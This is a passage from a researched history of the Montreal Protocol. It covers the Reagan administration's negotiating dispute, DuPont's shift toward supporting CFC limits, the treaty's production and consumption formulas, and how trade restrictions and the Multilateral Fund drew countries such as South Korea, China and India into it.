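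The EPA published its plan for research and workshops in January 1986, four months before the court order that Nangle cites as the reason for it. The order could not have prompted the plan, though the pending lawsuit may have. The settlement left the EPA free to decide against regulation, but it ruled out further delay without an explanation in the same year that governments hoped to sign a treaty.

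Congress added to the pressure in early 1987, when the Senate received two bills, by John Chafee and Max Baucus, to phase out 95 per cent of CFCs. Nangle traces the American negotiating position to these bills, but the position came first. According to a memo in the Reagan Library (2024), the State Department set it out on 28 November 1986:

- a freeze in the near term on combined emissions of the most damaging chemicals;
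- scheduled cuts of up to 95 per cent, leaving only uses without commercially available substitutes;
- regular scientific reviews, after which governments could change the list of chemicals, the schedule or the target.

That October, DuPont had made such a position easier to defend by announcing that, with the right incentives, substitutes could be available in volume within about five years.

The bills still gave American industry more to lose if the talks failed. In June 1987 the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, advised President Reagan that without an effective agreement, Congress and the courts might require the United States to cut CFCs alone. This would put American companies at a disadvantage and would not save the ozone layer. The council's memo does not mention any import restrictions in the bills. Without such restrictions, domestic cuts would have given American producers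 a strong reason to want a treaty but put much less pressure on their foreign competitors.

### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

Other agencies had approved the State Department's negotiating authority, some only at staff level. Early in 1987 several of them had second thoughts. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opposition, with support from the White House science office and parts of the Commerce Department and the budget office. Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow who preferred a freeze, asked in a February memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down.

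The cabinet committee met on 20 May. Benedick (1987) told the deputy secretary of state in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that the committee had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions". Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Edwin Meese, the attorney general and committee chairman, that a retreat could reopen the entire negotiation. He asked Meese to take the matter to Reagan promptly. Meese replied that the rest of the cabinet should give its views first.

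The opponents lost an important argument that month, when the President's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, compared the costs and benefits of the proposed cuts. The council concluded that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worthwhile.

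The economists relied on EPA projections of cancer deaths up to 2165, so the ratio was much less certain than it looked. The second cut accounted for only about 7 per cent of the lives saved. But the costs were so low that the benefits could have been several times smaller without changing the conclusion about the first stage. The analysis came from Reagan's own economists, whom his cabinet could not easily dismiss as environmentalists.

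Reagan had the council's options by 24 June and initialled his choices. He approved the freeze, the 20 per cent cut, and a second cut of 30 per cent that would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it. Only the EPA and the State Department had supported making the second cut automatic. The White House sent the instructions to the cabinet the next day (White House, 1987).

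Reagan also had to decide whether to ask for credit for the 1978 aerosol ban. The Interior Department and the science office wanted him to, but other countries had already refused, pointing out that the United States was still the largest consumer of CFCs. The State Department expected the demand to stall the talks, and Reagan dropped it. Two years earlier, the American expert had praised the Toronto Group's proposal because it would reward past action. Now the United States accepted 1986 as the baseline for every country, although it had already made most of its easiest cuts in the 1970s.

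Reagan's reasons for siding with the State Department are uncertain. On 18 June he wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. Benedick credited Shultz's intervention, and the National Security Archive also cites the economic analysis and the weakness of the administration's conservatives during the Iran-Contra scandal. Some historians mention the skin cancers Reagan had removed in 1985 and 1987, but their influence on his decision is speculation.

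### A limit on both production and consumption

By mid-1987 the Community and Japan had accepted limits on CFC-113 as well as on CFC-11 and CFC-12, according to the State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*. The European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union still opposed the second cut. In July, however, American officials reported that two Community members, Belgium and Denmark, privately supported the United States.

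The Protocol settled the dispute by limiting each country's total production and consumption of CFCs, without banning them in sprays or any other product. The OECD explains that controlling both kept any one region from gaining a disproportionate commercial advantage. Each government could choose which uses to cut, as the Community had wanted. Because the limits applied to actual output and not to capacity, the cuts would begin within a few years, as the Toronto Group had wanted.

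The Community could also meet much of its obligation by giving up CFC sprays. In 1984 aerosols accounted for 53 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold there. Their share was smaller once CFC-113 and CFC-114 were included, but eliminating them could still achieve the first cut and most of the second. This must have made the terms easier for European governments to accept.

The Protocol weights each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage that a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-12 and CFC-114 also have a weight of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. The formulas are:

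production = sum of (tonnes of each gas made × its weight)

consumption = production + imports − exports

Imports and exports use the same weights. Production excludes any amount destroyed by an approved method.

For example, suppose one industrial country made 80 kt of CFC-12 and 25 kt of CFC-113 in 1986, and exported 40 kt of the CFC-12. Its weighted production was 80 + (25 × 0.8) = 100 kt, and its consumption was 100 − 40 = 60 kt. A second country made no CFCs and imported 20 kt of CFC-12. The last two rows apply the 50 per cent cut.

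| | Exporting country (kt) | Importing country (kt) |
|---|---|---|
| Production, 1986 | 100 | 0 |
| Imports, 1986 | 0 | 20 |
| Exports, 1986 | 40 | 0 |
| Consumption, 1986 | 60 | 20 |
| Production limit after the cut | 50 | 0 |
| Consumption limit after the cut | 30 | 10 |

If the exporter makes its full 50 kt, it has to sell at least 20 kt abroad, because it can use only 30 kt at home. A limit on production alone would have let it keep all 50 kt, so its own users would have lost only a sixth of their supply, while the importing country might have received nothing. With a limit on consumption alone, the exporter could have made as much for export as foreigners would buy, including buyers outside the treaty.

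### The 1987 terms

UNEP's *Article 2* sets these limits, each as a percentage of the country's own 1986 level. The dates follow from the Protocol's entry into force on 1 January 1989.

| Chemicals | From | Consumption | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CFCs (11, 12, 113, 114, 115) | July 1989 | 100% | 100%, or up to 110% |
| Five CFCs | July 1993 | 80% | 80%, or up to 90% |
| Five CFCs | July 1998 | 50% | 50%, or up to 65% |
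| Three halons (1211, 1301, 2402) | January 1992 | 100% | 100%, or up to 110% |

Companies could use the higher production limits to supply developing countries, or to take over output from another member's plant when it closed. The exporter in the example could make up to 65 kt, but its own consumption would still have to stay within 30 kt. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could delay all the limits by ten years.

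The EPA explains that negotiators chose 1986 as the baseline so that no country could gain a higher limit by increasing its output during the talks. They also made the last cut hard to undo. A late UNEP draft would have let two-thirds of the members cancel it if they represented half of world consumption, but the final text required them to represent two-thirds of the members' total consumption.

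In the final days, delegates disagreed over what should bring the treaty into force. The draft would have taken effect once the United States and any other major producer ratified it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*, the Americans proposed a rule that would let any country with at least 10 per cent of world production block the treaty by staying out. They wanted to protect their companies from competitors outside it. The Soviet Union supported them, but Canada, France and several others objected. The head of New Zealand's delegation compared the idea to basing votes at the International Whaling Commission "on the size of your catch".

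The final rule required ratification by at least 11 members together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. It also required the Vienna Convention to be in force. The State Department put the American share of consumption at about 30 per cent, just short of the third needed to block the Protocol alone. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union could block it alone either, but the United States and one other large consumer could do so together.

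## Why DuPont came to support limits

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. For a decade it argued against new restrictions on the gases. In September 1986 it endorsed a worldwide limit, and 18 months later it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont had identified promising candidates to replace CFCs by the late 1970s, but then stopped working on them because customers would not pay more for a new gas while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it still needed about five years to produce substitutes in volume. These dates don't fit the common explanation that the company had found substitutes and wanted a treaty so that it could sell them.

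### The 1975 pledge

On 30 June 1975, two weeks after S.C. Johnson gave up CFC propellants, DuPont placed an advertisement in the *New York Times*. The company promised to stop making any compounds that "reputable evidence" showed to cause a health hazard by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the promise.

The pledge did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would decide, so DuPont could judge for itself. In 1979 the company still said that no one had detected ozone depletion. This was true, but the monitoring network of the time could not have detected a loss as small as the models predicted.

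Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry hurt itself by fighting every environmental law. Maxwell and Briscoe report that he had a senior vice-president, Richard Heckert, work with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the Toxic Substances Control Act. On CFCs he was more conventional. DuPont and other companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. According to the Greenpeace study, DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in July 1975, which is hard to reconcile with Maxwell and Briscoe's portrait of Shapiro.

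### What the loss of aerosols did to the business

CFCs had been a growing commodity business in which DuPont's size gave it an advantage. When S.C. Johnson and other consumer-goods companies dropped CFC propellants, they put as much as 25 per cent of that business at risk. DuPont was testing less harmful propellants, but shoppers and regulators moved too fast for it to bring them to market.

Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market. The EPA's figures suggest a similar loss, because American use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1985 was lower than American output in 1974 by an amount equal to a fifth of that year's world output. Maxwell and Briscoe blame the federal ban for the loss, although much of the decline in sprays came before the ban.

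With factories partly idle and prices flat, DuPont cut its manufacturing costs but still could not restore its profits. Meanwhile, ICI and Atochem went on selling propellant to European aerosol makers. DuPont therefore had good reason to fear another rule that applied only in the United States.

### Substitutes without a market

The search for substitutes started from the CFC molecule. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. Chemists had known of such compounds since the 1930s (Eugenie Dugoua, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, 2023). It was difficult to make them cheaply in bulk, test whether they were toxic, and redesign the equipment that would use them.

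DuPont spent about $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). In 1980 it reported that several compounds were environmentally acceptable and had the right physical properties for some uses, though not for all. Companies already made HCFC-22 in large quantities, and it could have replaced CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners if manufacturers had redesigned them.

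Around 1981 the producers stopped developing substitutes for CFCs. According to Dugoua, they expected the new compounds to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete". The scientific case for paying more also looked weaker by then. In October 1981 the manufacturers told UNEP, in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory*, that measurements showed slight increases in total ozone.

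The Greenpeace study argues instead that DuPont suspended the research because it knew the Reagan administration would not press for action. The two explanations overlap, since only regulation could create a market for a more expensive gas. In 1986 DuPont complained that neither the market nor regulatory policy had given it an incentive to commercialize substitutes. It did not mention that in 1980 it had helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the EPA's proposed freeze, which might have provided that incentive.

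### The change of position in 1986

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the ozone question. Steed was environmental manager of the Freon division, and McFarland was an atmospheric scientist hired a few years earlier. They knew from the industry's production data that other uses had made up for the lost aerosol sales. Using models and assumptions like those in a 1985 WMO report, they found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tried. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

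Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont asked the Alliance's other members to support a change of policy, and waited for the Alliance to announce its new position before making its own public. DuPont had helped create the Alliance to stop regulation, but the group became useful for persuading DuPont's customers to accept it.

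DuPont set out its new position in a statement that Joseph Glas, head of the Freon division, circulated on 26 September 1986. The company supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention to limit worldwide CFC emissions, but proposed no ceiling or date. It also asked the EPA to negotiate any American rules with producers, users and environmental groups, and to keep those rules consistent with international agreements.

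The statement was milder than the internal review. It said that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that the models all predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level. At the mid-1980s growth rate of 5 per cent a year, emissions would have reached three times that level in 23 years and five times in 33.

DuPont still described the science as highly uncertain, but it now saw that as a reason to support limits. In the 1970s it had argued for waiting because it expected answers fairly soon and world output was not growing. By 1986 output was back at its mid-1970s level, and DuPont thought the answers might take decades. This is a reasonable argument, although the EPA had made much the same one about growth in 1980, and DuPont opposed it then.

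European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, provided it allowed some growth.

### How dearer gases could pay better

DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12. The substitutes would be speciality chemicals, made in smaller amounts by complicated processes in plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies could afford to compete, so profit margins would probably be higher.

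A producer that charges five to ten times the old price can earn the same revenue from a fifth to a tenth of the volume. According to Andersen and colleagues, a team of experts working for the EPA in 1987 estimated that the new compounds would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. That implies a production cost of roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram. DuPont's expected prices, at five to ten times the CFC price, work out at $6.50 to $17.50. The two estimates come from different people, so the gap between them is only a rough sign of the possible profit.

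Most customers could afford the increase, because the gas was a small part of the price of a refrigerator or air conditioner. They worried more that a sudden change would make their existing equipment useless. The Greenpeace study quotes Glas as saying that, with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and 70 per cent of that about to disappear through regulation, there was "a tremendous market potential".

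CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. Dugoua cites figures showing that they accounted for 2.2 per cent of its revenue in 1986 and 0.9 per cent of its staff. The company could afford to lose this business, which made it easier to take a risk on a new one.

### From refusal to phaseout in March 1988

DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol but did not think the science justified an immediate cut in production. In February 1988 three senators asked it to stop making CFCs. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, refused on 4 March, writing that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

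On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed immediately recommended that DuPont curtail production, and on 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's letter, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. Glas gave the turn of the century as the target in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

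Dwight Bedsole of DuPont later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. But the vice-president for external affairs did raise the company's reputation. He argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. Mike Harris of ICI was unimpressed, since everyone in the business already knew that CFCs would eventually be phased out. Maxwell and Briscoe also see 1986 as the turning point and 1988 as an acceleration.

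DuPont made this commitment before the main substitutes were ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. The company was relying heavily on HFC-134a, which still had to pass years of safety tests. Another candidate, meant to replace a solvent used in electronics, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. In February 1989, the US Congress's auditing office was still reviewing the EPA's efforts to establish whether substitutes were safe (GAO 1989).

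Foam packaging was an exception. In April 1988 American makers of foam food containers agreed to replace CFCs with HCFC-22, a hydrogen-containing gas that DuPont and Allied had recently begun to market for the purpose. The switch cut the containers' potential to deplete ozone by 95 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Companies had been making HCFC-22 for years, but the packagers had lacked both FDA approval to use it with food and a reason to switch.

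### Science, profit, American law and European rivals

DuPont says it followed the science. This explanation has some support, because DuPont's scientists started both changes of policy and the second came within days of a major finding. But in 1987 DuPont thought the science justified only a limit on production, with no immediate reduction. Yet it supported a treaty that required a 50 per cent cut, so its view of the science can't be the whole explanation.

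Fear of American regulation explains much of the rest of DuPont's shift. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end CFC production within a decade, whereas DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials favoured the Montreal compromise over stricter domestic rules. The Greenpeace study quotes DuPont telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The threat of domestic rules is also consistent with when DuPont changed its position. In 1980, CFCs were already barely profitable and DuPont knew of the substitutes, yet it fought the EPA's freeze. By 1986, it no longer expected to defeat such measures.

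Rivalry with European producers explains why DuPont wanted the limit to be international. The aerosol ban had cost it sales while its competitors kept theirs, and its support for the Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that the terms would not favour European companies. But rivalry alone gave DuPont no reason to want limits, because having no new rules anywhere would also have treated all producers equally.

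Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. They write that DuPont backed an end to CFCs because it expected a competitive advantage in substitutes, but they cite no internal document as evidence. The company's behaviour suggests a weaker motive, since it resisted a fast phaseout until March 1988, and a producer eager to open a new market would have welcomed one. The prospect of profit probably did more to make DuPont accept regulation it already expected than to make it seek regulation.

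The original patents on CFCs expired decades before DuPont came to support limits, since General Motors patented the gases soon after 1928 and American patents then lasted 17 years. This undercuts one version of the profit story, that DuPont wanted to replace CFCs because its patents on them were about to expire. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part, and Andersen and colleagues trace the theory to people who denied that CFCs harmed ozone. In 1990, UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, made the more plausible point that companies could earn more from new compounds than from old ones that no patent protected.

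### Did the treaty lead to the substitutes?

DuPont revived its research on substitutes in 1986, before there was a treaty. Falkner reports that it then spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In the late 1970s it had spent an average of about $14 million a year, but prices had roughly doubled since then, so the 1988 budget only about matched the earlier one in real terms. The 1989 budget was about 50% larger.

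Dugoua tested whether the Protocol led to more research across the industry. She chose 14 potential substitutes and counted the American patents that mentioned them, by the year of application. The count was low and flat until 1987 and then rose steeply. Patents mentioning HFC-134a went from about one a year to about 30.

Patenting might have risen for unrelated reasons, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with other industrial chemicals, such as benzene, that had nothing to do with ozone. She made the comparison in two ways:

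- Treating each substitute separately, she found about 21 extra patents per compound per year from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent.
- Treating all 14 as a group, and comparing them with a weighted mix of other chemicals that had followed a similar path before the treaty, she found 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135 per cent.

The second figure is the better estimate of the total because 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one compound, and the first method counts those patents more than once.

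She also looked for signs that companies had hidden finished inventions until the treaty was secured. If they had, they should have rushed to patent them in the months after September 1987, before competitors did. But monthly applications rose gradually, and most of those from DuPont and Allied, the two leaders, date from after 1989. Within weeks of the signing, both companies did file a few patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. This is weak evidence for the European suspicion of a secret breakthrough.

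The comparison can't separate the effect of the 1987 treaty from the effects of later events. The effect first becomes statistically clear in 1989, after the Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's phaseout announcement, and the later years include tighter treaty limits and a new American law. Dugoua accepts that her estimate covers the original Protocol, its later amendments and national laws. Patent counts also miss some research. For example, DuPont's $70 million programme in the 1970s barely shows up in them.

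Still, the evidence is strong that most of the development work came after governments had committed to limits. In late 1987 and early 1988, 13 CFC producers set up joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of the new compounds, work that none of them could profit from alone. Before HFC-134a had regulatory approval, carmakers jointly promised to use it as soon as it was available, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production before 1993, but a year later DuPont was promising it by the end of 1990. The company introduced its first Suva refrigerants, a range of HFCs, in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. That was roughly in line with DuPont's 1986 estimate of five years.

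Chemical substitutes became a smaller business than DuPont had hoped. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based way to clean circuit boards that worked as well as CFC-113. Other electronics companies adopted similar methods or found ways to avoid cleaning the boards, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC trade. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, which DuPont had expected to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 per cent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals eventually moved to HFCs and similar gases. The rest switched to other technologies, leaked less gas, or disappeared.

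## How trade restrictions drew countries into the Protocol

Only states that accepted the Protocol had to obey its limits, and 24 countries signed it in 1987, most of them rich. A CFC maker facing a 50 per cent cut could build its next plant in a country outside the treaty and ship the gas back. Developing countries still used few CFCs, but millions of their people would soon be able to afford refrigerators and air conditioners, and India and China alone had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population. If these countries stayed out and made their own CFCs, their growing use could cancel the cuts elsewhere, much as the growth of CFC use in foams had cancelled the reductions from sprays.

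Article 4 of the Protocol restricts trade between states that have agreed to be bound by it (parties) and states that have not (non-parties). The negotiators later disagreed about its main purpose. Some thought they had written it to get more countries to join. Others said they had mostly wanted to stop the industry from moving abroad, and that the extra members were a side effect.

### What Article 4 restricts

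Negotiators took some time to agree on how strict the rules should be. A draft kept by UNEP still listed "ban", "restrict" and "discourage" as alternatives for exports of CFC technology. The 1987 text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, sets strict rules for trade in the chemicals but only mild ones for the technology.

| Trade with non-parties | Rule in the 1987 text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs and halons | ban within a year of entry into force | ban from January 1990 |
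| Exports of CFCs and halons | ban from 1993, for developing-country parties only | ban for all parties from 1993 |
| Imports of products containing them | list within three years, ban a year after it takes effect | ban on six kinds of product, due by May 1993 |
| Imports of products made with them | decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | no ban |
| Exports of CFC technology | discourage, and give no new subsidies | no ban |

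At first, industrial countries could still export CFCs to non-parties, but a rule in Article 3 made this unattractive. According to the treaty text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), from 1 January 1993 a party could no longer subtract these exports when calculating its consumption. For example, suppose an exporter consumed 60 kt in 1986 after selling 40 kt abroad. If half of those exports went to a non-party, its counted consumption would have jumped to 80 kt in January 1993, six months before its limit fell to 48 kt. To keep that customer, it would have had to supply its own users with 20 kt less. The OECD describes the rule as a way of encouraging exporters to persuade their customers to join.

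The separate export ban for developing countries probably follows from their ten-year grace period. A country whose limits had not started yet had no reason to worry about its counted consumption, so only an outright ban could stop it from supplying non-parties. The 1990 London Amendment extended the export ban to all parties.

The product list covers air conditioners for cars and trucks, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, aerosols other than medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastic foam. It took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected had a year from then to ban these imports. The parties never made similar lists for the chemicals they added later. Those chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could start, and the main producers had already joined.

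A ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them could have affected far more trade, because manufacturers used CFCs to make products ranging from electronics to flash-frozen food. In 1993 a panel of experts advised against such a ban. Laboratories could detect tiny residues in some of these products, but only at great expense, and a circuit board cleaned with CFC-113 held no detectable trace. The panel concluded that testing would cost much more than the benefit to the ozone layer was worth. The parties, meeting in Bangkok that year, agreed but asked the panel to review the question regularly.

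A non-party could avoid the restrictions without joining if it submitted data on its production and trade and a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* includes one that applied this exemption to Colombia. According to a government note from the Global Atmosphere Division, non-parties that declared their compliance and supplied the figures by 31 March 1993 would be exempt. The restrictions therefore penalized countries for ignoring the limits, and a country that met them could stay out for political reasons without harming its trade.

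The amended text in a second version of UNEP's *Article 4* also treats a country that has joined the Protocol as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. This rule mattered because many parties were slow to ratify the amendments. By late 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment and 72 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen Amendment.

### When joining starts to pay

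The economist Scott Barrett has argued since the 1990s that trade restrictions like these change the decision each government faces. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) sets out a simple version of the argument.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. If all ten give them up, each has a net gain of 15. But a country's own decision to give them up costs it 5 and brings it only 2, so it is better off by 3 if it keeps using CFCs, whatever the others do.

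Now add a treaty whose parties trade only with one another. Trade with each partner is worth 1. A country that joins keeps its trade with the parties and loses its trade with the non-parties, while a country that stays out does the reverse. If k of the other nine countries have joined, then:

gain from joining = 2 − 5 + k − (9 − k) = 2k − 12

| Other countries already in | Trade if it joins | Trade if it stays out | Net cost of giving up CFCs | Gain from joining |
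|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | −12 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | −6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 | +2 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 | +6 |

A country is better off outside the treaty if fewer than six others have joined, indifferent if six have, and better off inside if seven or more have. Once membership passes this tipping point of six, each new member makes the treaty more attractive to the rest. The OECD calls this an accelerator, because the market left to non-parties shrinks with each country that joins.

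The same rules discourage countries from joining when membership is below the tipping point. If nobody has joined, the first country to join loses all its trade and must also pay for the cuts. The ten countries can therefore remain without a treaty, even though each would score 24 if all joined and only 9 if none did. Staying out is also safer for a government that can't tell what the others will do, since joining gives it a higher score only if at least seven of the other nine join too.

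A treaty can avoid this problem by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified it. In the example, the right threshold is eight, because each of the eight then has seven partners. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in laboratory games in which players voted on whether to link trade to the public good. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Players imposed the link more often in the first version, but then often failed to cooperate. The second version gave better results overall.

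Barrett and Dannenberg see the Montreal Protocol as a treaty of the second kind. It could take effect only once its members accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so non-parties would have at most a third of the market from the first day. The threshold did what the theory requires, but it came out of the dispute over who could block the treaty, and the negotiators don't seem to have had a tipping point in mind.

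The tipping point also differs between countries. An exporter that sells mainly to the United States and Europe reaches it as soon as those two markets have joined the treaty, even if a hundred small countries have not. A country with a huge home market and few exports may never reach it.

### Why the threat had to be credible

A trade ban hurts both sides. In the example, each party that refuses to trade with a non-party gives up a payoff of 1. If non-parties expect the parties to back down, the threat of a ban won't change what they do.

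Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains why the parties' threat to restrict trade was credible. When some countries limit an activity, production tends to move to countries without limits and emissions there rise, which economists call leakage. A ban on CFC imports from non-parties prevents this, so the parties had their own reason to enforce it. Their chemical companies presumably did too, because the ban kept out cheap CFCs from competitors that faced no limits.

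Barrett also points out that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. The parties' choices fit this pattern. They banned imports of CFCs and refrigerators from non-parties, which were a small part of what they imported. They decided against banning electronics, which would have been far more painful to give up, although the reason they gave was the cost of detection.

According to Barrett, the parties never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. This is broadly true of the ban on products, since most countries with much to lose had joined by the time it was due in 1993. It is less accurate for the chemicals, because the ban on importing them took legal effect in January 1990, before China, India and South Korea had joined.

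Trade threats do not always work. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled an agreement on fuel use between two groups of countries that differed from each other. They found that an embargo against free riders could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases an embargo would have kept the agreement stable, but the threat of one was not credible. Payments among the members could sometimes make it credible.

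### South Korea and Taiwan

Writers on the subject mention South Korea most often. It acceded on 27 February 1992, although it had a real alternative to joining. Its factories supplied 36 per cent of the CFCs and similar chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of the cuts were also much higher than the aid South Korea could expect.

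South Korea's electronics industry exported $13.5 billion worth of goods in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. Electronics makers relied on CFC-113, so the country had to consider a possible ban on products made with CFCs. It joined the Protocol more than a year before the parties decided that such a ban was not practical. The possibility of that ban may therefore have influenced South Korea's decision more than any sanction the parties adopted.

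South Korea had other reasons to join. As a developing country, it initially qualified for the ten-year grace period and could expect help with new technology. Multinational companies had also made clear that they would stop making and using CFCs, so its exporters would have had to change their methods sooner or later. Financial aid explains little of the decision, however. South Korea soon lost its developing-country status because it used more than 0.3 kg per person, and when it regained the status in 1994, it accepted the parties' request not to draw on the fund for developing countries.

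Taiwan could not join the Protocol. It is not a member of the United Nations, and the Protocol is open only to states and to regional organizations such as the European Community. The exemption for non-parties that comply with the Protocol also refers to a "State", so Taiwan had no clear right to it. Taiwan still adopted the Protocol's limits on its own and ended its CFC consumption at the start of 1996, on the timetable for industrial countries.

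Taiwan is arguably better evidence for the effect of trade than South Korea, because it could not draw on the fund or vote in the meetings. Its electronics companies sold to the same American and European customers as South Korea's. Taiwan may also have wanted the diplomatic credit, but that alone seems a weak reason to accept the faster of the two timetables.

### China, India and the Multilateral Fund

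In 1986 China and India together used about 49 kt of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, compared with about 842 kt for the United States, the European Community and Japan. Both governments objected to limits on their development to solve a problem that other countries had caused. Both also had home markets large enough to support their own CFC industries, so losing access to foreign CFCs was not much of a threat.

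The ten-year grace period did not persuade most developing countries to join. Apart from Mexico, very few had joined before the parties met in London in June 1990. China and India said openly that they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

At the London meeting, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into it according to the UN's scale of contributions, and it covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, the extra cost of doing without CFCs. Developing and industrial countries each have seven seats on its executive committee. Without consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

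The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with another $80 million for the accession of China and India. China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. The parties then agreed on $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. Barrett reports that contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007.

The Fund's spending was modest for the reductions it bought. In 1997 the World Bank's projects under the Fund totalled $250 million and would end the use of over 50,000 tonnes a year, at about $5,000 for each tonne of annual use. Projects run by two UN agencies cost between $7,000 and $8,000 a tonne.

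Aid and trade restrictions can reinforce each other. In the ten-country example, a payment of 3 would cover a newcomer's net cost of giving up CFCs. The newcomer would then benefit from joining once five others had joined, instead of seven. Those five would together gain 15 from its accession, 10 in ozone protection and 5 in trade, which is much more than the payment.

The OECD gives a similar account, in which the Fund brought in China and India, and the trade restrictions then made it sensible for practically every other country to join. It adds that nobody can separate the two effects. The dates support this, because China, South Korea and India all joined after the import ban took effect in January 1990 and the parties agreed on the Fund that June, but before the export and product bans of 1993. South Korea joined before India, so it did not wait for both China and India, though the OECD's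 sequence might suggest that it did.

Countries were slow to join before 1990 even though the grace period was available from the start, which suggests that it was not the main reason they joined. The slow start is weaker evidence against the trade rules because, although they were also in the 1987 text, the first ban did not take effect until 1990 and the toughest came in 1993.

Developing countries could join the Protocol and still increase their use of CFCs for years. Between 1986 and 1994, Chinese use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled, from 46.6 to 90.9 kt, and Indian use nearly tripled, from 2.4 to 7 kt. Both increases were legal because developing countries did not have to freeze their CFC use until 1999. *Who will win the ozone game?*, an analysis of the bargaining, concludes that this grace period made the agreement less stable, and that developing countries could have obtained more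 money than they did.

According to the OECD, the aid also led some countries to quickly acquire new plants for making ozone-depleting chemicals so that they could claim more compensation for closing them.

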